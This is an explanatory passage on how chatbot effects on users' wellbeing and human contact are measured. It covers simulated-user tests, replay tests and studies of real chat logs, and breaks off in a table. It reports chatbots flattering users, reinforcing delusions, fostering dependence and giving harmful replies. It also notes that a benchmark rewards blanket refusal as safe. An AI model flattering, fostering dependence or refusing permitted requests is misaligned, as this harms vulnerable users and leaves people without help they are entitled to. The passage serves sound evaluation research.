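Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the effects they found intensify or level off over months or years. The long-term effects of chatbots used as treatment are also unclear. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks.

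Paid participants on a schedule also can't increase their use as Daniel did, from three evenings a week to seven. If displacement comes mainly from growing use, a trial that prescribes ten minutes a day prevents the effect it is meant to measure. Long observational studies allow use to grow, but researchers then can't be sure what caused the growth.

### Grades as surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers often can't wait years to learn whether a drug saves lives, so they use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for strokes, but heart rhythm turned out to be a very poor one for deaths after a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, such drugs suppressed the irregular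 beats, but patients taking them died at a higher rate than those taking a placebo.

A developer that takes a rising share of acceptable replies as a sign that its users are better off is using the grade as a surrogate endpoint. To justify this, the grade would have to meet three conditions:

1. It moves when the model changes. If every model scores 99%, the grade can't distinguish a model that isolates people from one that doesn't.
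2. It predicts the person's outcome. People whose chatbots get better grades should, for example, have more human contact six months later than similar people whose chatbots get worse ones.
3. Changing the grade changes the outcome. When a developer alters a model so that its grade improves, its users' lives should improve as a result.

Irregular heartbeats met the first two conditions but failed the last, and chatbot grades could fail in the same way. Some models give worse replies to people in distress, so low grades might be associated with isolation only because isolated people have harder conversations. Improving those replies would be worthwhile, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce isolation.

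Researchers can test whether a model's grade predicts its effect on human contact by randomising people between models. For a pair of models, let $\Delta S$ be the difference in their grades and $\Delta Y$ the difference in their users' contact with other people after, say, six months. Each trial gives one pair of numbers. If $\Delta S$ predicted $\Delta Y$ across many pairs of models, a developer could reasonably use the grade to make decisions about new models.

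### A better grade with less human contact

Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to one of two invented models. Model A is thoughtful and very enjoyable to talk to. Model B is duller and occasionally ends a reply with a clingy line that the rubric forbids. After six months, the averages are as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that pass | 98% | 93% |
| Hours a week with the chatbot | 7 | 2 |
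| Hours a week taken from time with people | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Hours a week with people gained through the chatbot's advice | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Net change in weekly hours with people | −2.3 | −0.5 |

Model A has a better grade than Model B and gives better social advice. Its users spend more time with it because it is good, and they end up with 1.8 fewer hours of human contact a week than Model B's users.

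In both columns, the share of chatbot time that replaces time with people, $d$, is 40%. The net change is $0.5 - 7d$ for Model A and $0.3 - 2d$ for Model B, so Model A does worse, and the grade ranks the models backwards, whenever $d$ is above 4%. The logs would show the hours of use, but not $d$.

The example assumes that people spend more time with the better-graded model, which may not be true of real models. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Penalising flattery might therefore also reduce displacement. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect is larger, so a better grade could mean more displacement or less, and the grade can't yet serve as a surrogate for it.

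### Whether anyone has linked grades to outcomes

No published study appears to have tested a developer's safety grade under all three conditions with human contact as the outcome. In 2026, Mitchell and colleagues were still calling for measurements of people that researchers can causally link to chatbot use.

Kirk and colleagues come closest to linking ratings of single replies with effects over time. They had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models for relationship-seeking, from 1 to 10, and scored their own altered versions of Llama in the same way. The score changed with the alterations, and random assignment showed how the alterations affected people. Attachment rose with the score up to $\lambda = 0.5$ but was lower at $\lambda = 1$, where participants seem to have found the model too much. A developer who toned down an extremely warm model to a moderately warm one would have improved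 its grade but, on these results, increased its users' attachment. The median model released in 2025 was at about $\lambda = 0.28$, so toning down most of that year's models would probably have reduced attachment. Over four weeks, the score predicted no detectable change in social health.

Ibrahim and colleagues also used a language model to check how sycophantic their chatbots' replies were before and during the experiments. Their trial therefore gives some support for using a sycophancy grade as a surrogate for users' satisfaction with other people, but none for using it as a surrogate for time spent with them. The trial tested only a few styles of one model, so it does not show that the grade works across models from different companies.

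In the OpenAI–MIT trial, the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across the assigned conditions, but loneliness and social contact did not differ significantly. This is a reason not to assume that behaviour within a conversation predicts effects outside it. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's sense of closeness to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether the model was personalised. If the amount of use matters more than the wording of the replies, a grade for wording measures the less important factor.

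In medicine, researchers have tested whether good answers lead to good outcomes for the people who get them. DHInsights describes a study of nearly 1,300 people in the United Kingdom, in which language models working alone were near perfect at identifying health conditions. People who used the models did far worse than the models alone, and no better than a control group using the usual internet sources. That gap appeared within a single task and could be measured against a correct answer, but there is no correct answer for how many friends a person should see during months of chatbot conversation.

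## Testing with simulated long conversations

The British health study found a gap because it tested the models with people instead of on their own. Evaluators can't spend months doing that with every new chatbot, and it would be wrong to steer vulnerable people towards one that might harm them. Many evaluators now use a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays a person in a test conversation. This costs little, and nobody gets hurt if the chatbot gives bad advice.

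A typical test works like this:

1. Evaluators write a *persona*, a description of the person the second model will play. In Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, one persona is a depressed user who has been cancelling plans and avoiding people, and who keeps checking whether that is okay.
2. The second model takes the persona as its instructions and writes an opening message.
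3. The tested chatbot replies freely, the simulated user responds to that reply, and they continue until they reach a limit or the simulated user ends the conversation.
4. A grader, usually a third language model, scores every reply, the whole conversation or both.
5. The evaluators combine the scores.

The third step is what fixed tests lack, because the user's messages there don't depend on the chatbot's replies.

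### Combining the scores

The table shows four invented conversations with one chatbot. A grader scored each reply from 0 (dangerous) to 4 (excellent), and a 0 or 1 counts as a failure. The trend is the average of the last three scores minus the average of the first three.

| Conversation | Scores | Mean | Worst reply | Trend | Any failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 | No |
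| One lapse | 4, 4, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 0 | +1.3 | Yes |
| Decline | 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 | 3.2 | 2 | −1.7 | No |
| Recovery | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.0 | 1 | +2.0 | Yes |

The conversation with the lapse has the highest mean rating of the four, but almost nobody would call it the best if the reply rated 0 described a suicide method. Ranking by the worst reply puts that conversation last, but it also puts the decline above the recovery, even though the recovery ends with better replies. The trend identifies the decline, but it gives the lapse a favorable +1.3 only because the bad reply came early.

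Across all four conversations, 92% of the replies pass, but half of the conversations contain a failure. A developer could truthfully publish either figure.

The choice between scoring replies and scoring whole conversations also matters more as tests get longer. If a chatbot fails at a constant rate per reply, the share of passing replies stays the same, but the share of conversations with at least one failure rises, as in the earlier calculation with a 1% failure rate.

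A conversation in which every reply scored 4 would be perfect by all of these measures. Daniel's chats would look much like that, and when every reply scores well, no formula for combining the scores can detect cumulative effects.

### OpenAI's dynamic tests

OpenAI added simulated users to its published tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm shortly before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant in 2026. Its models were already scoring close to full marks on some of the older tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI now grades every reply the model writes in a conversation and reports the percentage that comply with policy. The simulated users are meant to be realistic but adversarial. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published in April 2026.

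| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 93.7% |

These tests should detect degradation better than the fixed ones, because the thread contains the model's own earlier replies and the grader marks all of them. GPT-5.1 Thinking did much worse than its successors, especially on mental health. On self-harm, GPT-5.5 had a failure rate of 6.3%, up from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI published the new score without commenting on the increase.

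GPT-5.5 failed on emotional reliance in 1.9% of its replies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations or their length. If each had 20 replies, the share containing at least one failure could be anywhere from 1.9%, if the failures filled a few conversations, to 38%, if each fell in a different one. OpenAI could report the actual share without new tests, since its grader has already marked every reply. It could also publish the failure rate by reply position, which would show whether the model gets worse as conversations go on.

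The emotional-reliance test may also have little room left to show differences between models. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 score 0.4 points apart, near the top of the scale, and a grade that hardly changes between models can't serve as a surrogate endpoint. The grader also still checks only whether each reply breaks the policy, so a model could pass even if the simulated user spent the whole conversation explaining that they had stopped seeing friends.

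### More failures or more chances to fail

*CompanionSafe*, which includes the safety filter described earlier, also tests chatbots with simulated users. The test's 1,300 settings each combine an invented user, a companion character for the chatbot to play and a scenario meant to provoke one kind of harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or control. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. The researchers ran ten chatbots through every setting four times, with conversations of one, three, five and seven exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 marked a conversation unsafe if the chatbot showed the harmful behaviour anywhere in it.

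On average, 9.8% of conversations were unsafe with one exchange, 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. The researchers conclude that safety risks increase as interactions become longer. That is true of whole conversations, but a chatbot that replies seven times has seven chances to fail. If every reply had the same 9.8% failure rate as in the one-exchange test, and failures were independent, 51% of the seven-exchange conversations would have been unsafe, nearly twice the actual figure. The same calculation, done separately for each chatbot, overestimates the unsafe share for nine of the ten. The exception is MiniMax-M3, which was unsafe in about 18% of seven-exchange conversations against a predicted 17%.

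The researchers also recorded when the unsafe seven-exchange conversations first went wrong. Of these, 16% did so at the first reply, 40% at the second or third, 28% at the fourth or fifth, and 16% at the sixth or seventh. Combined with the overall rate, this means that a conversation that had not yet gone wrong had roughly a 6% chance of doing so at each of the second and third replies, but only about 3% at each of the last two. This decline fits the idea that some conversations are risky from the start, though the data don't show how a chatbot behaves after its first failure.

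The simulated user also seems to have paced its requests. The first reply in a seven-exchange conversation failed less than 5% of the time, about half as often as the only reply in a one-exchange conversation. A simulated user with only one message probably has to make its most difficult request immediately. Some of the difference between short and long tests may therefore come from the simulated user's behaviour.

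SIM-VAIL, a test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as permission for a risky action or emotional closeness. They ran each of the 30 personas three times with each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each reply and each whole conversation on 13 risks, including dependence, reassurance cycles and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs. The paper reports over 90,000 ratings of individual turns, but 6,367 exchanges with 13 scores each make about 83,000. The total passes 90,000 only when the scores for whole conversations are included.

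Grok 4 had the worst average score for concerning behaviour and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best. Scores generally got worse as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. They also worsened earlier and more sharply when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or to have their suffering glorified. Some conversations got steadily worse, some went wrong early and stayed that way, and others recovered. The simulated user could end the conversation once it judged that it had found what it was looking for. The later replies therefore came disproportionately from conversations that had not yet gone badly wrong, and the real decline may be steeper.

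Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the decline to loops in which supportive replies feed a user's vulnerability, such as the reassurance cycle in OCD described earlier. These loops would be a cumulative effect, but the reply scores are poor evidence for them because Claude Opus 4.5 scored each reply after seeing only that reply and the message just before it. The scores therefore worsened either because the replies became worse in a way that was visible without the history, or because the user's messages became harder to answer well.

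Conversations that scored badly as a whole even though every reply scored well would be evidence of accumulation. There were probably few of these, since the average reply score correlated with the whole-conversation score at 0.87. As a check, GPT-5.2 graded the same conversations, and its overall risk scores correlated with the original judge's at 0.9. Within ten exchanges, reading the whole conversation therefore seems to add little to reading the replies one by one.

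OCD had the lowest risk scores of the vulnerabilities tested, even though it provides the best evidence that harmless answers can do damage when repeated. The chatbots may have handled it well, but the conversations may also have been too short to show the harm. The median conversation had eight exchanges, and someone with a reassurance compulsion may ask the same question for months.

### Thirty simulated days

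Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to cover a longer period in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*. Their system, TSJ (Theater-Stage-Judge), simulates a month of daily chats between a companion chatbot and a user aged 3 to 29, with up to seven exchanges a day. After each day, a director model reads the chat and updates scores for the user's psychological states, such as loneliness or separation anxiety, by at most 0.2 each on a scale from 0 to 1. The system turns these scores into an inner monologue, which guides what the simulated user writes the next day. The chatbot's only record of previous days is three short summaries.

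Shen and colleagues tested six models on 24 risks, with simulated users at three levels of vulnerability for each risk. This made 432 trials and 12,960 simulated days. GPT-4.1 scored each day from 0 to 4 on the risk being tested.

They conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, are needed for a stable estimate. This rests on the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the score on the first day:

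$$R_t = 100 \times \frac{\#\{\, i : m_i(t) \ge m_i(1) \,\}}{N}$$

Here $m_i(t)$ is the average of trial $i$'s daily scores from day 1 to day $t$, so $m_i(1)$ is its score on the first day. # is the number of trials that meet the condition, and $N$ is the total number of trials. $R_t$ is always 100% on the first day, and by day 30 it had fallen to between 37.5% (MiniMax-M2.5) and 55.6% (GPT-4o).

The trouble is that $R_t$ also falls for a chatbot that never changes. Take an invented one that scores 4 on 90% of days and 3 on the other 10%, at random, from the first day to the last. Nine in ten trials start with a 4. Each of them drops out of the count on its first 3 and can never return, because one 3 is enough to keep the average below 4 for good. The remaining tenth start with a 3 and can never drop out. So

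$$R_t = 100\left(0.9^t + 0.1\right)$$

which is 100% on day 1, 45% on day 10, 22% on day 20 and 14% on day 30. The chatbot's expected score was 3.9 on every one of those days.

Here, $R_t$ mostly reflects luck on the first day, because a trial that starts with an unusually good score will tend to fall below it later. If the invented chatbot scored 4 on 62.5% of days instead, $R_t$ would end at 37.5%, the same as MiniMax-M2.5, and would settle within a point of that value by day 10. An unchanging chatbot can therefore produce a plateau too.

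This doesn't prove that the real models were stable. MiniMax-M2.5's curve falls more slowly than the invented one, averaging 48% over the month compared with about 42%. A real decline could explain the difference, but so could a mixture of trials in which bad days were common and trials in which they were rare. Shen and colleagues report no control for an unchanging model in their main text. A simple control would be to shuffle the 30 daily scores within each trial and recalculate $R_t$. If the curve looked the same, the order of the days wouldn't matter, and there would be no sign of harm building up. Plotting the average score for each day would be even simpler.

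The measure also penalises models that start well. GPT-5 was the safest of the six models on average, but its $R_{30}$ was the second lowest, at 43.1%. Each model's figure comes from only 72 trials, so its standard error is about six points, while neighbouring models in the ranking are mostly about three points apart.

TSJ's ordinary averages don't have this problem, and some of them are directly relevant to displacement. The two lowest scores, both for users aged 19 to 29, were 1.92 out of 4 for promoting autonomy and 2.06 for "social bridging", which means reconnecting the user with people offline. In the rubric, a 2 means a vague or evasive reply with no direct violation. So on average the models did little to point lonely young adults towards other people, and a test that checks only for forbidden content would have passed many of these replies.

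Shen and colleagues also let later events change earlier grades. When a day scores 0 or 1, the grader looks back for the reply that led to it and takes a point off the score for the day of that reply. This is meant to catch replies that "appeared acceptable when scored in isolation", which is the right target for measuring cumulative effects. But the search begins only after an openly risky reply, and Daniel's chatbot never wrote one. The grader also sees the outcome before looking for a cause, which makes it easy to find one.

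### Grading the whole conversation

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) advise against relying on single-turn tests, partly because effects can accumulate within a conversation. Their test covers only suicide risk, and its grader reads the whole conversation. It uses 100 personas, including a control group of ten with no suicide risk, and Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each persona.

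The grader answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and was clear about the limits of AI. In each area, the grader answers the most serious questions first, and the first fault determines the rating. This is a version of the worst-reply rule, applied to each area separately. The four possible ratings are best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm and not relevant, so each chatbot's result is a table of 20 numbers. Belli and colleagues admit that this makes chatbots harder to compare, but they worry that developers could train towards a single score. They estimate that testing one provider's chatbot costs about $220.

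The rubric marks a chatbot down for repeating unnecessary safety questions. Each question might be reasonable alone, so a conversation-level grade can catch a problem here that a blind reply-level grade can't. But the grader judges each conversation independently. Daniel asked about skipping the quiz in eight different conversations, so under this design a grader would see the question only once each time.

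To check the grader, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from an earlier version of the test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the automated grader agreed with their majority view at 0.81. In half of the conversations, the grader marked the chatbot as failing to check properly whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

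Each of the four models tested as grader missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians had put at high potential for harm. The clinicians were an imperfect standard too, because when two of them disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm. Belli's team has since expanded the personas from 10 to 100, so these figures don't describe the current version exactly.

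### How closely simulated users resemble people

The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems, but gave their writing style a median of only 3 out of 5, mainly because the simulated users repeated themselves. Belli and colleagues report that early versions of the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and narrated their feelings between asterisks. After the researchers told the simulated users to leave once the chatbot stopped being useful, many ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

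Simulated users also deviate from their instructions. Bentley and colleagues told each one how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts, at one of three levels. Clinicians' ratings matched the intended level 36.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Most mismatches were off by just one level, but users who reveal little are the hardest to help and the most important for a test to portray accurately. The problem is probably worse for displacement. Daniel rarely mentions the calls he didn't make, but a language model told to play a man who is losing touch with his friends would probably bring it up.

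Which model plays the user can matter as much as which chatbot is being tested. *CompanionSafe* compared four simulated users on the same 130 settings and the same three chatbots. The share of unsafe conversations ranged from 5.1% with GPT-4o mini as the user to 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. *CompanionSafe* used Gemini for its main test because it provoked the most failures. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting rates don't show how often real companion users get harmful replies.

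The models that play users have their own safety training, which can interfere with the simulation. Gemini's filters cut short 819 of *CompanionSafe*'s 52,000 conversations (under 2%), but these may well have been some of the darkest.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) put more effort into keeping their simulated users in character. A clinical psychologist helped select nine personas, including people with eating disorders and post-traumatic stress. Before each message went out, a second model scored how well it fitted the persona, the scenario and the recent conversation. If the score was too low, the simulated user tried again, up to twice. These checks agreed closely with human judgements.

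Juneja and Lomidze also tested the live Replika app. They began with 40 get-to-know-you exchanges because companion apps often behave differently on a new account. They classed 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. In scenarios where users with eating disorders talked about compensating for food, the figure was 62.5%.

In 2026 Anthropic announced a $5 million programme to fund independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Its guidance for applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn test and calls for checking graders against human experts. The simulated-user tests vary in how closely they follow this guidance.

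| Test | Distinct personas or settings | Check on the grader |
|---|---|---|
| *CompanionSafe* | 1,300 | Agreement of 0.95 with human annotators |
| VERA-MH | 100 | Agreement of 0.81 with clinicians, on an earlier version |
| TSJ | 72 | Agreement of 0.79 with three experts |
| SIM-VAIL | 30 | One psychiatrist, an author of the paper, reviewed 15% of conversations |
| OpenAI's dynamic tests | Not published | Not published with the scores |

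The agreement figures are based on different statistics and different kinds of human judge, so small gaps between them mean little. If five of 100 conversations contained a failure, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 11%, which is too wide to distinguish between most current chatbots.

Anthropic wants tests to penalise excessive caution as well as harm. *CompanionSafe* counts declining or redirecting as safe, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. Anthropic also warns against letting a model grade itself or closely related models. In SIM-VAIL, one Claude model played the user, another graded the conversations, and the top-scoring chatbot was also Claude. GPT-5.2 scored similarly, which makes it less likely that the grader favoured its own family, but a Claude chatbot might still handle a simulated user more easily when Claude plays it.

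Finally, Anthropic asks evaluators to be open about how simulated users differ from real ones, and to check simulations against real use where possible. For displacement, the main difference is that a simulated user has no friends to stop seeing. When the director in TSJ raises a user's loneliness by 0.1, the increase is a language model's guess about how that day's chat would have affected a person. A simulation of Daniel could show whether a chatbot would tell him for the eighth time that missing one night is fine, but not whether he would otherwise have gone to the quiz.

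## Grading real conversations and whole user histories

Evaluators can use developers' records of real conversations instead of simulating users. They can have a new model continue an old conversation, classify what happens in real chats, or count the people whose chats contain a warning sign. Depending on the method, they may examine anything from a single reply to months of a person's messages.

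### Continuing a conversation that went wrong

Anthropic calls its replay test "prefilling". People who press the feedback button on Claude's website share their conversation with the company anonymously. Staff selected shared conversations in which users had written about mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm, including some that older Claude models had handled badly. They gave each conversation to a newer model as if that model had written the earlier replies, and graded how it continued. The old replies act as precedent, which makes it harder for the newer model to change course. Anthropic also ran a version of the test for sycophancy. The table shows how often each model corrected course.

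| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 36% | not published |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not published | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 10% |

Opus 4.5 has the best published score in one column and the worst in the other. The columns aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic did not choose the sycophancy conversations for having bad replies. Some may have contained little to correct, so the 10% doesn't mean Opus 4.5 flattered people in the other 90%. The gap between Haiku and Opus is more informative.

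Anthropic also tested sycophancy in simulated conversations, with one Claude model playing the user for dozens of exchanges. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Both results for Opus 4.5 can be right, because it may rarely start flattering people but also rarely stop once a thread is full of flattery. Failing to stop would matter to someone deep in an old thread when the developer replaces the model behind it.

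Replay scores can also change a lot between versions of one model. Anthropic first published a score of 70% for Opus 4.5 on suicide and self-harm, then corrected it to 91%, explaining in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) that the lower figure came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5. The 21-point difference is larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but within the margin of error of Opus 4.5. Anthropic's experts also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes gave inaccurate information about whether helplines keep calls confidential, a fault that could easily go unnoticed in a pass rate for changing course.

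### What fixed past turns can and cannot test

The main advantage of a replay is that real people wrote the user's messages. They hint, change the subject and make spelling mistakes, and evaluators don't have to worry about how well a language model imitates them. Every model also gets the same history.

But the user was responding to the old model, and a replay, like other fixed tests, ends before anyone responds to the new one. It also can't show whether the new model would have let the conversation go wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this, describing the test as a measure of recovery from a less aligned version of Claude.

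OpenAI has applied the same technique to ordinary traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from June 2026, describes taking recent conversations with identifying details removed, cutting each one off at a certain point, and having an unreleased model write the next reply. This avoids two weaknesses of invented test prompts, which may not resemble real use and which a model may recognise as a test. *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI's summary of the work, adds that staff can check the forecast by measuring the same behaviours after release. Few safety tests are checked against live use like this. When OpenAI compared its seeded long tests with live use in 2025, the results conflicted on whether GPT-5.1 Thinking had improved on emotional reliance.

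Replaying old conversations may accurately predict how often a new model will give bad replies, but it doesn't predict how people will use the model. In the earlier invented example, Model A displaced more human contact than Model B because people spent more time with it. A replay would give both models the same old conversations, whose length depended on the old model. It could correctly predict that 98% of Model A's replies would pass without showing that people would spend more time with it.

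Replays also usually cover only one conversation. Daniel, the invented user whose contact with other people fell over twelve weeks, asked about skipping his pub quiz in eight separate chats. Replaying any one of them would show the model a tired man asking a reasonable question, without the other seven chats.

### Classifying companion chats

Researchers can also search real chats for signs of trouble in what users write. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified, or saying that one no longer needs to talk to anyone else. A second list covers 35 harms that people experience as a result. Because the lists are separate, the researchers could examine how often the behaviours and harms occur together without assuming that everyone attached to a chatbot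 is harmed by it.

The researchers applied the lists to chats that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier study. After removing screenshots and pure role-play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five annotators read each transcript, and the researchers kept only the labels that a majority agreed on. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 9.8% of the users' messages contained one. The annotators found harm linked to the chatbot in 12 conversations (10.5%).

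The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The two most common behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, made up 62% of labels, and Nguyen and colleagues don't consider either harmful in itself. One user got the companion label for asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy" and offering to listen. The labelled messages were also concentrated in a few transcripts, with five containing 61% of them. Half of the affected transcripts had four or fewer labelled messages, and one had 294.

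The harm figure also needs careful reading. Most of the recorded harms were negative feelings, and some of these were reactions to a bad reply. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. Grading that single reply could have identified the problem. The next most common harm was dependency, which is very close to emotional dependence on the AI, one of the 14 behaviours, so it is unsurprising that the two often appeared together.

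The behaviours closest to displacement were the rarest. Five messages, in five transcripts, suggested that the user didn't need to talk to other people, and one showed the user compulsively returning to the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could spot the behaviours automatically. At least one setup did satisfactorily on 12 of the 14 behaviours, but none found any of these six messages.

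Six messages are too few to show that models can't learn to find such statements. This method may also be a bad fit for compulsive return, which is a pattern in the timing of someone's visits. Only 63 donors' files had usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less. The annotators recorded displacement of human contact as a harm only once. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably miss it when users don't mention it, so the single case is almost no evidence of how common it is.

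### A week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude's consumer website. They looked for chats that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values, which they call "disempowerment potential". One language model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar chats.

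Severe potential to distort someone's sense of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In such a conversation, Claude might confirm a user's belief that colleagues and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. It was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use and would therefore pull down an average over all conversations.

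Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it. Ratings were well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it.

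This suggests that the problem with OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 is more general. People rated the conversation poorly when they could tell that something had gone wrong, and well when they couldn't. Thumbs ratings are therefore least useful for harms that a person doesn't notice. The evidence is limited because only some people leave ratings, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply. Such ratings also don't go directly into training. In a test of a model that Anthropic uses to imitate human preferences, selecting replies that it scored highly neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering ones by much.

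The automated ratings are also rougher than their agreement with human ratings suggests. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

For harms that build up slowly, the more important limit is that Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, because privacy restrictions prevented them from linking a person's chats. They could identify someone who sent a message that Claude had drafted and then came back to the same thread to say "it wasn't me", but not someone who expressed the same regret in a new chat or to a friend. They therefore treat their figures for people who had actually been disempowered as a lower bound.

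Such a study would barely detect Daniel's case. The written criteria count a case as mild when the user asks for input on minor decisions and keeps the final say, so his chats would receive at most eight mild ratings in twelve weeks. The criteria reserve "moderate" for people who regularly hand over decisions, but a grader who sees one conversation can only judge how regularly the user does so within it.

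### Nineteen complete logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers far fewer people but many more of their chats. Its logs contain 4,761 conversations from 19 participants who reported psychological harm. The average conversation had more than 80 messages, but half had 14 or fewer, so someone grading a typical one would read something quite short.

Some of the researchers' findings only make sense across conversations. Participants who believed their chatbot was conscious wrote messages to paste into each new chat so that "their" chatbot would return, then checked that it was the same one. One participant kept improving such a message, and the chatbot claimed the message had caused "emergent behavior". A grader who saw only one of these chats might take the pasted message for a role-play prompt, but the whole history shows someone working for weeks to preserve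 a companion they believed was conscious.

Many of the participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm, so the logs can show what harmful histories look like but not which features distinguish them from harmless ones. Declarations of affection for a chatbot, for example, might be just as common among contented users. The researchers make the same point and advise against using their 28 labels to decide who is delusional.

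Unlike the larger studies, this one has evidence from journalists who investigated what happened to some of the participants, and their reporting supported the logs' account of events. Journalists can't investigate millions of users, so their work can't replace automated methods, but this is one of the few cases in which anyone has checked a chat history against events in the user's life.

### Counting people instead of messages

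OpenAI estimates that heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appears in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages, so the rate is five times as high when counted by user as when counted by message.

If attached users write as many messages as everyone else, a fifth of their messages show signs of attachment, since $0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2$. If they write five times as much, which seems plausible, the share is 4%. Either way, most messages from the people OpenAI is worried about would look ordinary. Anyone who sampled messages from all of ChatGPT would find a sign of attachment in about one in 3,300 and might dismiss the problem, even though 0.15% of the more than 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite is about 1.2 million people.

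A rate per message can also improve without anyone being better off. Suppose OpenAI launches a popular spreadsheet tool and its existing users start sending twice as many messages, with all the extra ones about spreadsheets. The share of messages showing attachment would fall from 0.03% to 0.015%, but the number of attached people, and therefore the rate per user, would stay the same.

A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people appear every week. If they do, about 0.15% of users are affected constantly throughout the year. If entirely different people appear each week, the yearly share could be as high as 7.8% ($52 \times 0.15\%$). Someone losing touch with friends over months is an example of the first case. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing how many of the people identified in one week were still showing signs three months later.

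### When most of the flags are wrong

These counts depend on automated detectors, because nobody can read hundreds of millions of people's messages. The rarer a problem is, the more a detector's mistakes matter. Let $p$ be the share of users who have the problem, $s$ the detector's sensitivity (the share of affected users it flags) and $c$ its specificity (the share of unaffected users it leaves alone). The share of flags that are correct is

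$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Take OpenAI's 0.15% as the true rate and imagine an excellent detector, with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
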